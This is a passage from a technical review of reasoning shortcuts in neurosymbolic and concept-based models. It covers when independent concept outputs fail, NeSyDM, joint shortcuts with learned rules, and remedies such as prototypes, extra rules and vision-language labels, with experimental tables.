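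Faronius and Dos Martires used a test task with pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, where the label is negative only when both digits are 1. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from the negative examples. When it sees a 1 in a pair with a positive label, it can then infer that the other digit is a 0. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this task has no reasoning shortcuts if the same network reads both digits. The task therefore showed that independence can help when the labels determine the concepts, but it could not test cases where the labels leave the concepts ambiguous.

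Marra and colleagues add that neurosymbolic AI does not require independence, which is a choice made in particular models. DeepProbLog programs can express dependent concepts through a shared cause. For example, a program could include a hidden coin flip that produces a red light on heads and a pedestrian on tails. The red light and the pedestrian would each have probability 0.5, with no chance that both are absent. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that this is possible but note that experiments on shared benchmarks normally use a fixed program without such additions. The criticism therefore applies to most of the trained models in this literature, but not to every program their languages can express.

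### When independence is enough

The 2025 paper on shortcuts also gives a test for when an independent model can represent uncertainty between shortcuts. The test uses a chosen set of valid maps, each of which gives every true combination of concepts a reading. An independent model can mix all the maps in the set only if, for every true combination, their readings agree on some concepts and include every possible combination of values for the others.

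For a scene with only a pedestrian, the condition gives the following results:

| Readings the model should consider | Can independent outputs represent the doubt? |
|---|---|
| "Pedestrian only" and "both" | Yes, with a certain pedestrian and an uncertain red light |
| "Pedestrian only" and "red light only" | No |
| All three stopping combinations | No |

The condition holds, for example, when the label directly reveals one concept and carries no information about another. Van Krieken and colleagues regard such rules as uninteresting in practice. Representing every possible weighting of the shortcuts has a stricter requirement. A model can do so only if each true combination has at most two readings, which must differ in a single concept.

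Two-bit XOR fails the test because an independent model that gives each bit probability 0.5 also gives half its probability to combinations with the wrong label. In 20 training runs, every independent model learned the labels, but 11 of them flipped every digit. The independent models were highly confident whether or not they read the digits correctly.

van Krieken and colleagues then compared independent models with two more expressive designs. A joint model has one output for each combination, and an autoregressive model predicts the second digit after taking its own answer for the first into account. They trained each with the standard loss and with a "uniform" loss, which pulls the model towards equal probabilities for all combinations consistent with the label. The table gives percentages for XOR and for the task without shortcuts from the dispute above.

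| Model | Loss | No shortcuts: concept accuracy | No shortcuts: concept calibration error | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Standard | 99.9 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 55.0 |
| Independent | Uniform | 46.3 | 30.2 | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| Joint | Standard | 69.3 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| Joint | Uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive | Standard | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 55.0 |
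| Autoregressive | Uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 99.9 | 10.2 |

The expressive models became well calibrated on XOR only with the uniform loss. With the standard loss, the autoregressive model was as overconfident as the independent one, so removing the independence assumption is not enough to make a model express uncertainty, even though it allows the model to do so.

The uniform loss treats every consistent combination as equally likely, even when other examples could show which one is correct. On the task without shortcuts, it reduced the autoregressive model's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%. Van Krieken and colleagues present the autoregressive model as able to handle both tasks, but no single loss gave the best results on both. A developer who does not know whether a task has shortcuts would therefore not know which loss to choose.

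### Uncovering concepts step by step

An expressive model with one output per combination of concept values is practical for two digits but not for 21 driving concepts. Autoregressive models need fewer outputs, but they make it hard to add up the probabilities of all the combinations consistent with a label. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proposed a compromise that treats concepts as independent within each step of a multi-step process.

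Their model, NeSyDM, starts with every concept masked, meaning its value is unknown. The network uses the image and the concepts uncovered so far to predict each masked concept independently. The model then uncovers some of them by sampling from these predictions, and repeats until no masks remain.

In the driving case, the model might begin with probability 0.5 for each concept and uncover the red light first. The network can then assign probability 1 to a pedestrian if the model draws "no red light", and probability 0 if it draws "red light". Over many runs, half the results are "pedestrian only", half are "red light only" and none is an empty road. This works only if the model uncovers the two concepts at different steps, because uncovering both at once would bring back the 0.25 chance of neither.

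Training is more complicated because the true concepts are unknown. NeSyDM draws a candidate concept vector that fits the correct label, using its own current predictions, and masks part of it. The loss then has three parts:

- The first rewards the network for restoring the masked concepts.
- The second rewards it for reaching the correct label from the partly masked vector. Its predictions are independent at this step, so existing fast methods for adding up probabilities still work.
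- The third rewards variety among the candidates, so that they cover all the readings that fit the label.

The variety term has much the same purpose as the disagreement term in BEARS, but it acts within one model, so there is no need to train several networks or choose how many to use. But a prediction takes several passes through the network, and drawing candidates that fit the label is NP-hard in general. NeSyDM therefore needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or an approximation.

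van Krieken and colleagues tested the model on rsbench tasks, including rule-based driving, and on a path-planning task. There the concepts are the costs of crossing each square of a map, and a standard search algorithm finds the cheapest route. They report the best accuracy among neurosymbolic predictors, together with strong calibration. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM equals or improves on BEARS both in calibration and in concept accuracy on data unlike the training data.

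### Using the doubt to choose annotations

A well-calibrated model can show that a concept is ambiguous, but the labels still do not determine which reading is right. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. A shortcut-aware extractor assigns probability 0.5 to each reading, both when a scene contains only a pedestrian and when it contains only a red light. If the ambulance goes only when the extractor rules out a pedestrian, it will not hit one, but it will also wait at every red light. Telling pedestrians from red lights requires information beyond the labels.

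Uncertainty can help people decide where to get that information. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a model selects the examples that a person should annotate. They used a task similar to Kand-Logic, in which the model must decide whether a third picture shares the pattern of the first two. The extractor processes the objects one at a time and can confuse shape with colour, for example by classifying every red object as a square, every blue one as a circle and every yellow one as a triangle.

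The experiment began with annotations for ten red squares, because without them the model did not learn even the labels well. In each round, the model then requested the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p(s, c | x) log p(s, c | x), summed over all shapes s and colours c.

With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 annotation requests. DeepProbLog without BEARS levelled off at around 75%, no better than when objects were chosen at random. An overconfident model assigns low entropy to objects it misclassifies, so entropy does not help annotators find its mistakes. Label accuracy was high for all the models throughout, so it could not have helped them choose objects either.

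## 2023 to 2026: Shortcuts when the rules are learned or take other forms

Most of the models discussed so far receive correct rules from a person. Concept-based models also learn the rules from data. They have the same two stages as a neurosymbolic predictor, but the second stage is a simple trainable layer, such as a weighted sum, that people can inspect to see which concepts led to a prediction. If such a model trains on labels alone, the labels must determine both what the concepts mean and how they combine. The model can then learn wrong concepts and a wrong rule that compensates for them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this combination a joint reasoning shortcut.

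### A wrong rule for wrong digits

The main example is MNIST-SumParity, in which a model receives two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The intended solution is to read both digits, add them and check whether the sum is odd. But if the training data leave out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, a model can instead read each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtract the second number from the first.

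| Pair | Example | Correct label | Difference | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes |
| Odd, odd | 7 and 3 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Odd, even | 7 and 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Even, odd | 2 and 7 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | No |

The model predicts every training pair correctly and every other pair incorrectly. If a person had supplied the correct rule, reading the digits this way would still be a reasoning shortcut, but a less harmful one. The model would read 2 and 7 as 0 and 1, add them and correctly predict an odd sum.

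A joint shortcut can also combine correct concepts with a wrong rule. Suppose a model reads every digit correctly and stores its rule as a table with an answer for each of the 100 digit pairs. The training data do not constrain the 25 entries for an even digit followed by an odd one, so 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tables fit every training label, but only one is correct. Bortolotti and colleagues often trace the wrong rules in their experiments to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler functions than the intended ones.

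### Which differences are harmless

When a person supplies the rules, the output "3" stands for the number three, so a network that confuses 3 with 7 gets sums wrong. Learned rules don't fix the meaning of each output in advance. If the network consistently swaps 3 and 7, and the learned rules swap them back, the model still behaves as intended.

Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if its concept remapping α and its rule β have the form

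α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here π changes the order of the concepts, ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one, and β* is the correct rule. The learned rule undoes both changes before applying β*. A joint reasoning shortcut is any pair (α, β) that reaches the highest possible likelihood but does not have this form.

By this definition, a driving model that learns its own rule and swaps pedestrians with red lights has made no mistake. A person can discover the swap and correct the names with a few annotated scenes. They must still do this before reusing the extractor with other rules, such as the ambulance's emergency rule.

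A collapse always does harm, because no rule can recover a distinction that the concepts have lost. But concepts can keep every situation distinct and still be wrong. Suppose one concept is active when there is a red light, and the other is active when there is a red light or a pedestrian, but not both. All four situations get different concept values, and the rule "stop if either concept is active" is always right. However, the second concept doesn't correspond to any single property of the scene, so renaming it can't fix the problem.

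### When labels determine both concepts and rules

The counting formula from 2023 extends to this setting. The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support} − C,

summed over all deterministic pairs (α, β), where C is the number of harmless pairs. Fixing β to the correct rule gives back the original formula. Under the same assumptions about the data as in the earlier theory, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if the count is zero and the inference layer satisfies extremality, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics.

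MNIST-Add meets this condition when one network reads each digit separately. If the network gave two digits a and b the same name, the rule would have to output two different answers, a + a and b + b, for the same pair of names. The ten digits must therefore get ten different names, and the training pairs then determine every entry in the rule's table. The 10! valid solutions are all harmless renamings. The argument fails for MNIST-SumParity because a + a is always even.

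The number of joint shortcuts also depends on which concepts a person considers the true ones. If the intended concepts in MNIST-SumParity were just "odd" and "even", giving all odd digits the same name would be correct. The task would then have no joint shortcuts, provided the training data included all pairs.

### How many more shortcuts a learned rule allows

Bortolotti and colleagues extended the countrss tool to joint shortcuts and applied it to small versions of MNIST-SumParity in which every pair occurs in training. Some of the figures are estimates.

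| Digits | Rule given | Rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 | 445 billion | 17,400 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(The paper describes the second row as the digits from 0 to 4, but the figures match a hand calculation with only four digits.)

The first row is simple enough to check by hand. The network must give 1 a different name from both 0 and 2, or the labels would conflict. Of the readings that do this, six give all three digits different names, and the labels then fix all nine entries of the rule's table. The other six give 0 and 2 the same name. They use only four entries, and the remaining five can take either value, so each of these readings fits 2⁵ = 32 tables. That makes 6 + 6 × 32 = 198 pairs of a reading and a rule. The network may also swap the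 positions of the two digits, which doubles the total to 396. Twelve of these pairs are harmless, leaving 384 shortcuts.

Most of the increase in the third column therefore comes from table entries that the model never uses. These entries don't affect its predictions, but they matter to someone who reads the rule or corrects a concept by hand. When they are left out of the count, learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

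### What the trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several concept-based models on labels alone and compared them with DeepProbLog, which received the correct rule:

- The concept-bottleneck model learned weights for pairs of digits.
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) learned a table of answers using fuzzy logic, and a variant used probabilities instead.
- An adaptation of BEARS learned one table and then trained several concept extractors to use it.
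- The self-explaining network (SENN) learned to weight its concepts differently for each input.

All of them read each digit separately. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the learned names to the true ones as well as possible, so that a consistent renaming would not count as an error. They scored each rule by giving it the true concepts under the matched names. The table gives average F1 scores in percent over five runs, and the collapse score on a scale from 0 to 1.

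| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | given | 99 | 43 | 0.36 | given |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 0.66 | 54 |
| DSL | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 0.80 | 52 |
| DSL with probabilities | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 0.80 | 50 |
| BEARS with a learned rule | 76 | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 0.22 | 36 |
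| SENN | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 0.01 | 53 |

On sums, where the theory rules out joint shortcuts, the concept-bottleneck model and DSL learned both the digits and addition almost perfectly. On parity, every model predicted the labels well but had poor concepts, and the learned rules did about as well as guessing or worse.

The two DSL models behaved almost exactly like the collapse in the example. A network that uses one name for all even digits and another for all odd ones has a collapse score of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. After matching, it gets two of the ten digits right. Each of those has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, and the average F1 over all ten digits is about 7%. Its rule also does badly on the true digits, because training used only four of the table's 100 entries.

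Even on sums, the concept-bottleneck model was not guaranteed to learn correct concepts. Training the model without the small entropy term in its loss left label F1 at 98% but lowered concept F1 from 99% to 74% and rule F1 from 100% to 37%. The theorem applies only to models that reach the highest possible likelihood and whose inference layers satisfy extremality, so this model must have failed at least one of these conditions.

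More realistic images gave similar results. In one task, models sort computer-generated scenes of two to four objects into three classes. One class requires a large cube and a large cylinder, and the other two have similar conditions. The concept-bottleneck model classified the scenes with an F1 of 99%, but its concepts scored 19% and its rule 1%. DeepProbLog's concepts scored only 25% even with the correct rule.

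On BDD-OIA, the concept-bottleneck model scored 62% for labels, 43% for concepts and 42% for its rule, while DeepProbLog scored 69% for labels and 44% for concepts. The concept-bottleneck model had a collapse score of 0.06, compared with 0.88 for DeepProbLog. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the concept-bottleneck model may have collapsed little because it fit the labels poorly. For the same reason, its errors on this data set are weaker evidence of joint shortcuts than its errors on parity.

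### Remedies that stopped working

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept-bottleneck model on the biased version of MNIST-SumParity, which has no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. They varied two kinds of supervision. Concept labels identify the digits, and rule labels train the rule layer on the true digits and the correct answer. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

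| Concept labels | Rule labels | Labels, training-type pairs | Labels, new pairs | Rule, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| None | All | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| All | None | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| All | All | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Without concept labels, the model scored 1% on new pairs, far worse than guessing. All of these pairs have odd sums, so it almost always answered "even". It had apparently learned that a sum is odd only when the first digit is odd and the second is even, a rule that holds for every training pair.

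Concept labels alone were not enough because the rule could still give any answer for the missing pairs. The same problem can occur when two concepts nearly always appear together in training, since the rule can use either one. Rule labels alone failed because MNIST-SumParity has many ordinary shortcuts even with the correct rule, so training still did not require the network to tell 3 from 7.

Only the model with full supervision of both parts labelled new pairs well. Its rule score was 69%, and Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from this that even this model lacked the intended semantics. That score varied widely between runs and may exaggerate the problem. All 25 new pairs have the same label, so if this F1 score is averaged over both labels, one wrong entry would cut it roughly in half.

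The remedies that need no annotations did worse. The researchers tested an entropy penalty, reconstruction and contrastive learning, separately and together, on ordinary MNIST-SumParity with varying amounts of concept supervision. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. None of these remedies improved the concepts or the rule, though contrastive learning reduced collapse.

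This is surprising because, in theory, preventing collapse should be enough here. If all pairs occur in training and each digit has its own name, the labels determine the rule up to a harmless renaming of the digits. If the rule were given instead, 28,800 one-to-one readings would fit the labels, and only one would be correct. The collapse score may miss the problem, because a network can score close to 0 while giving several names to differently written 3s and reusing those names for 5s. SENN had almost no collapse on parity but a concept F1 of only 49%.

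Bortolotti and colleagues also discuss the remedy that worked best in 2023, training on several tasks that share concepts, but they did not test it with learned rules.

### Rules about sequences and graphs

Reasoning shortcuts also occur when a rule covers more than one input. Umili and colleagues (2023) studied sequences of images, with rules written as formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The concepts are the symbols shown in the images, and the label records only whether the whole sequence satisfies the formula. The researchers converted each formula into an automaton, which moves between a few states as it reads the symbols, and made the automaton differentiable so that a network could learn from the sequence labels. The network learned to classify single images with high accuracy without image labels, but whether this is possible depends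 on the formula.

For example, suppose each image shows a key, a door or an empty floor. If the formula requires a key and a door in any order, the network can swap the two without changing any label. If the key must come first, the swap fails, because a key followed by a door would be read as a door followed by a key. When the training data contain every possible sequence, only the correct reading satisfies the second formula's labels. But if the only sequences are a key followed by a door and two images of an empty floor, the network can also read the empty floor as a key or a door. Temporal order can remove a shortcut that a rule about a single image would allow, if the data contain the right sequences.

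DeLong and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of failure in systems that predict missing links in biomedical knowledge graphs, which record known relations between entities such as drugs and proteins. Their own system predicts these links to help explain how drugs work. It learns weights for rules that describe biologically plausible paths through the graph. The link is the label, and the intermediate steps on a path take the place of concepts. Their system and similar ones often made correct predictions by favouring nodes with many connections, a tendency known as degree bias, rather than by following the biological rules.

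Marconato and colleagues cite both papers among the formal work showing that shortcuts are hard to deal with, but the two cases fit the definition to different degrees. The image sequences involve a concept remapping, as digit sums do. In a knowledge graph, every node already has a fixed meaning, so a system that takes the wrong path gets the right answer for a bad reason without mistaking one protein for another. This is closer to the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark.

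### Foundation and language models

Large pre-trained models, such as language models, may have the same problem. They often answer correctly although nobody has annotated the intermediate concepts or given them a fixed set of rules. Neither the counting theorem nor the experiments with learned rules cover these models. Marconato and colleagues discuss them among extensions and open problems in their 2026 overview, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave extending their theory to language models for future work.

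The main obstacle is that the definition requires a known set of concepts and a separate layer that uses them. Marconato and colleagues write that it is still unclear how, or even whether, abstract concepts arise in neural networks. Without identifiable concepts, researchers cannot write down α or count its alternatives. A language model's written explanation does not solve this problem. If a model gives the right answer after a wrong intermediate step, it may have used the wrong concept or computed the answer in a way the explanation does not describe.

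Besides the 2024 benchmark's tests of CLIP, one result relates more closely to these models. In work on interpreting language models, cited by Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues (2025) prove that a variant of the concept-bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels when training also favours sparse solutions. The proof gives conditions under which one kind of model avoids joint shortcuts, but it does not establish how often language models learn them.

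## 2025 and 2026: Remedies that need few concept labels

When a person supplies the rules, annotating the concepts is still the most dependable way to teach them to a network. It also takes the most effort, because an extractor that sees the whole input may need annotations for every combination of concepts. Remedies without annotations, such as entropy penalties and reconstruction, take much less effort but often fail on biased data. Recent research has therefore tried to make better use of a few labels.

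A developer can use a few labels to correct the concept names after training, but Marconato and colleagues point out that this repairs a swap but not a collapse. To prevent a collapse, the developer has to use the labels during training.

### One labelled image per concept

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia do this with prototypes, which are reference points computed from labelled examples. The method has four steps:

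1. A person labels at least one image of each concept value. For digits, ten images are enough.
2. A network f maps every image to a point in an embedding space, where similar images should lie close together.
3. The prototype m_c for a concept value c is the average (centroid) of the points for its labelled images.
4. The probability of c for a new image x depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

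p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²), summed over all values c′ of the concept.

Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4, 3 from the prototype for 9, and much more from the others. Its probability of being a 4 is then 0.88, and its probability of being a 9 is 0.12. The rules use these probabilities as before, so prototypes work with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN). Training applies the usual loss to the unlabelled examples and adds a second loss, which is lower when the network places any further labelled images near the right prototype.

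Expanding the squared distance suggests why this helps. In −‖z − m_c‖² = 2m_c·z − ‖m_c‖² − ‖z‖², the last term cancels in the fraction, so the formula is equivalent to an ordinary output layer with weights 2m_c. In a standard network, training can set these weights freely, so images of 4 can be classified as 9 whenever the sums allow it. With prototypes, the weights depend on where the network places the labelled images. If training moves handwritten 4s towards the prototype for 9, the labelled 4 tends to move with them, which also moves the prototype for 4.

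Andolfi and Giunchiglia give a different explanation. They prove that the rules push an image towards or away from each prototype, and that the strength of the push depends on how close the image already is to that prototype. But the gradient of an ordinary softmax layer has the same form, so the link between weights and labelled images seems to be the more important difference.

### The clustering assumption

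A flexible network could still place the one labelled 4 correctly and put all other 4s with the 9s. The theory excludes this by assuming that all images of a concept value lie closest to the same prototype, and that images of different values lie closest to different prototypes. The closest prototype may still have the wrong name. Under this assumption, a deterministic map α fits the training data if

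β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support, and αᵢ(g) = gᵢ whenever the value gᵢ has a labelled example.

(The printed formula joins its conditions in a way that no map could satisfy once two values have labels, but the proof makes the intended meaning clear.) Labelling every image of the same values would impose the same condition, so in theory one labelled image per value rules out as many shortcuts as thousands per value.

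The result depends heavily on this assumption, which excludes collapses from the start. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the only shortcut without a collapse is the complete exchange of even and odd digits, and a single labelled digit would rule that out. However, training is not guaranteed to produce such clusters, and Marconato and colleagues warn that good prototypes may be hard to find for concepts that are entangled or have no clear visual form.

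### Results with prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia used ten labelled images for MNIST-EvenOdd and nine for Kand-Logic, the task with patterns of coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, they used 126 frames with all 21 concepts annotated, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels. The table gives average concept F1 scores in percent. The middle column gives the scores of ordinary networks pre-trained on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies for the digits and shapes.

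| Task | Predictor | No concept labels | Pre-training | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic | LTN | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The digit results are a large improvement over the remedies from 2023. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested those remedies on the same task, DeepProbLog and LTN needed both an entropy penalty and annotations for every 4 and 9 to reach similar scores, and no combination brought the Semantic Loss above 46%. Prototypes may not be essential for every predictor, though. With ordinary networks, repeating the pre-training before each pass through the sums gave scores of 94% for the Semantic Loss and 81% for DeepProbLog,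 but only 19% for LTN.

On Kand-Logic, models learned the concepts almost as well with pre-training as with prototypes, but prototypes raised DeepProbLog's label F1 from 80% to 99%. All of these models used an object detector that first cut out each shape, so their extractors were already factorised.

The method needs a label for nearly every concept value. If a value has no label, its prototype starts at a random point near the average of the known prototypes. On Kand-Logic, leaving out one value reduced DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 94% to 65%, and leaving out two reduced it to 42%.

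A newer version, Soft-PNet (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*), also uses one labelled image per concept value but no longer needs a separate rule-based loss for each task. It first computes a collection of concept combinations that fit the rules. For each training example, it then selects several that lead to the correct label and weights them by their probability under the prototypes. Suppose a pair of images labelled 10 has two candidates, (4, 6) with probability 0.40 and (9, 1) with probability 0.06. Their weights are then 0.87 and 0.13, and training pushes the network to read the first image as a 4 with probability 0.87.

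Digit accuracy was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on small Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid. A similar search without prototypes reached 27% and 32%. Renaming the digits never changes whether a Sudoku board is valid, so the method has to learn which digit is which from the labelled images. Galván-López and colleagues report concepts about as good as those of the original prototype method, with up to 50% less training time per pass. Their experiments do not include driving scenes.

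### Rules and constraints in one matrix

Prototypes give the network more information about the concepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Akihiro Takemura and Katsumi Inoue, July 2026) instead changes how the rules act on the network's outputs.

The network has one output between 0 and 1 for each atom, a basic statement such as "this image shows a 6". A matrix has a row for each rule and two columns for each atom, one for the atom and one for its negation. Its entries mark the conditions of each rule. If n conditions have the truth values w₁ to w_n, the rule applies to the degree

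max(0, w₁ + … + w_n − (n − 1)).

The same matrix also encodes each constraint as a rule that derives an extra atom, z, whenever the outputs violate the constraint. Training pushes z towards 0. The constraint rows target constraint satisfaction shortcuts, where a network meets a constraint trivially. The direct link between outputs and atoms is meant to reduce both these and what the paper calls cognition shortcuts, where the network gives concepts the wrong meaning.

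The test for trivial satisfaction removes all labels for the digit 6 and adds the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a rotated image as a 9. Let p be the output for "the rotated image is a 9" and s the output for "the original is a 6". With the matrix, the violation is max(0, p − s), so raising s reduces it as much as lowering p. With probabilities, the violation is p(1 − s). If p is 0.3 and s is 0, raising s by 0.1 reduces this violation by 0.03, while lowering p by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1.

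The matrix method recognised 92% of the 6s. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 98%, and the other six models between 0% and 8%. When 9 was the missing digit, the matrix method recognised 66% and DeepStochLog 96%. Takemura and Inoue argue that their network can satisfy the constraint only by classifying the digit, because its outputs must be close to 0 or 1. But an output of 0 for "the rotated image is a 9" also satisfies it. The trained network classified only 22% of the rotated 6s as 9s, so it seems to have learned both the digit and part of the shortcut.

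The test for wrong meanings starts with MNIST-Half and gradually adds sums, each with its own rule. The table gives digit accuracy in percent. NeurASP is an older system that combines networks with answer set programming.

| Method | Original sums | Also 0 + 2 | Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
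| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 27.1 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images for these five digits, so the matrix method apparently read only those correctly on the original task, as a shortcut would. Adding the equation 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only one valid way to read the digits, so the later gains come from easier training rather than from removing more shortcuts.

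Shortcuts alone cannot explain the other predictors' low scores. With all the added sums, the labels determine every digit, yet DeepProbLog still read almost none correctly. In the 2024 BEARS experiments, it read 43% of the digits correctly even on the original task. The differences in score may therefore reflect failed training more than resistance to shortcuts. The printed rule for the sum 5 is also questionable, because it accepts only 2 and 3 as the two digits. Taken literally, it would reveal the digits and exclude the shortcut from the beginning.

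On ordinary MNIST-Add, digit accuracy was 88.5% with the matrix calculation and 91.7% when Takemura and Inoue multiplied the truth values instead. They tested only simple logic programs on digits and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real images.

### Labels from vision-language models

Models that relate images to text could replace human annotators. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), by Debole and colleagues, compared labels from these models with expert annotations on three data sets. On CUB, which has bird photographs and 112 concepts, the best model, G-DINO, had precision and recall above 90%. On CelebA, which has portraits and 39 concepts, the best model, LLaVA, was above 67% on both measures. On Shapes3d, which has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the best model, CLIP, barely exceeded 30%.

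The simplest pictures had the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that label quality depends on whether the model saw similar descriptions in training, as it probably did for hair colours and eyeglasses. Larger models might label better but would cost more to run. The Shapes3d result is discouraging for research on shortcuts because many test tasks in that field also use artificial shapes.

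Poor labels are especially risky for prototypes. At 30% label precision, about seven in ten prototypes based on a single image would come from the wrong concept. Using more images per prototype would help only if the labeling errors were not systematic. Human annotations for left turns on BDD-OIA reinforced a collapse in 2023, and consistently wrong machine labels could do the same.

### Extra rules and contrastive learning

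Developers can also add rules that separate concepts the original rules treat alike. For the small driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights cannot both be on. If the training data include a pedestrian at a green light, a network that labels the pedestrian as a red light will break this rule.

An unrestricted extractor can avoid the conflict by no longer reporting the green light, which has no effect on the label. Six kinds of scene are possible, of which two mean "go" and four mean "stop". Without the new rule, six concept vectors lead to "stop", which gives 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 valid maps. With the rule, only four vectors lead to "stop", which gives 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024. The rule removes most of the shortcuts, but 1,023 remain. Some tasks have no useful rule to add. In addition tasks, for example, the definition of addition is fixed. On BDD-OIA, Takemura and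 colleagues had to fix all 21 concepts before their automatic repair method succeeded.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, by Tengwei Song and Robert Hoehndorf, adds such rules as preferences. The method multiplies the probability of each concept vector that breaks a rule by a factor below 1, then rescales the probabilities. Suppose the factor is 0.1, the scene shows a pedestrian at a green light, and the network is certain that the light is green. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.6 and "red light" 0.4, the probability of "stop" is 0.63. With those two values swapped, it is 0.48. Without the preference it would be 0.76 in both cases, so the preference steers training towards recognising the pedestrian.

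This effect disappears once the network is certain. If the network gives "red light" probability 1, "stop" also has probability 1 after rescaling, even though the rule is broken. The shortcut therefore remains an optimal solution. When a rule may be wrong, a soft preference is safer than a strict rule, because one false strict rule can give the true concepts probability zero. Song and Hoehndorf report that their method helps only when the added knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the labels leave.

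Contrastive learning needs no concept labels and is easier to train than reconstruction. However, it has no formal guarantee, and it did not improve the concepts in the experiments with learned rules. It also requires the altered copies of an image to show the same concept as the original, which rules out turning a 6 upside down, since it would look like a 9.

### Which remedies worked on which tasks

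Marconato and colleagues compare the remedies in the August 2026 version of their overview. "Yes" means that a remedy prevented all shortcuts, "no" that it did not, and a dash that they list no test.

| Remedy | Digit sums | Kandinsky patterns | 3D scenes | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prototypes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on several tasks | Yes | – | – | – |
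| Abduction | Yes | – | – | No |
| Reconstruction | Yes | – | – | – |
| Entropy | – | – | – | No |
| Factorisation | – | No | – | – |
| Extra rules | – | – | – | – |
| Smoothing | – | – | – | – |
| Contrastive learning | – | – | – | – |

Some ratings for digit sums are too generous because that column combines easy and hard versions of the task. In 2023, reconstruction alone left concept F1 near zero on MNIST-EvenOdd. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found a concept F1 of 3% for Abductive Learning on the same task. Pre-training and labelled images raised this to 93%, but label F1 was then only 17%. The 2023 experiments also fill two of the gaps. Factorisation prevented every shortcut on full MNIST-Add but not on MNIST-EvenOdd, even with an added entropy penalty. For prototypes, the "yes" for 3D scenes has less support than the others because *Right for the Right Reasons* includes no such task.

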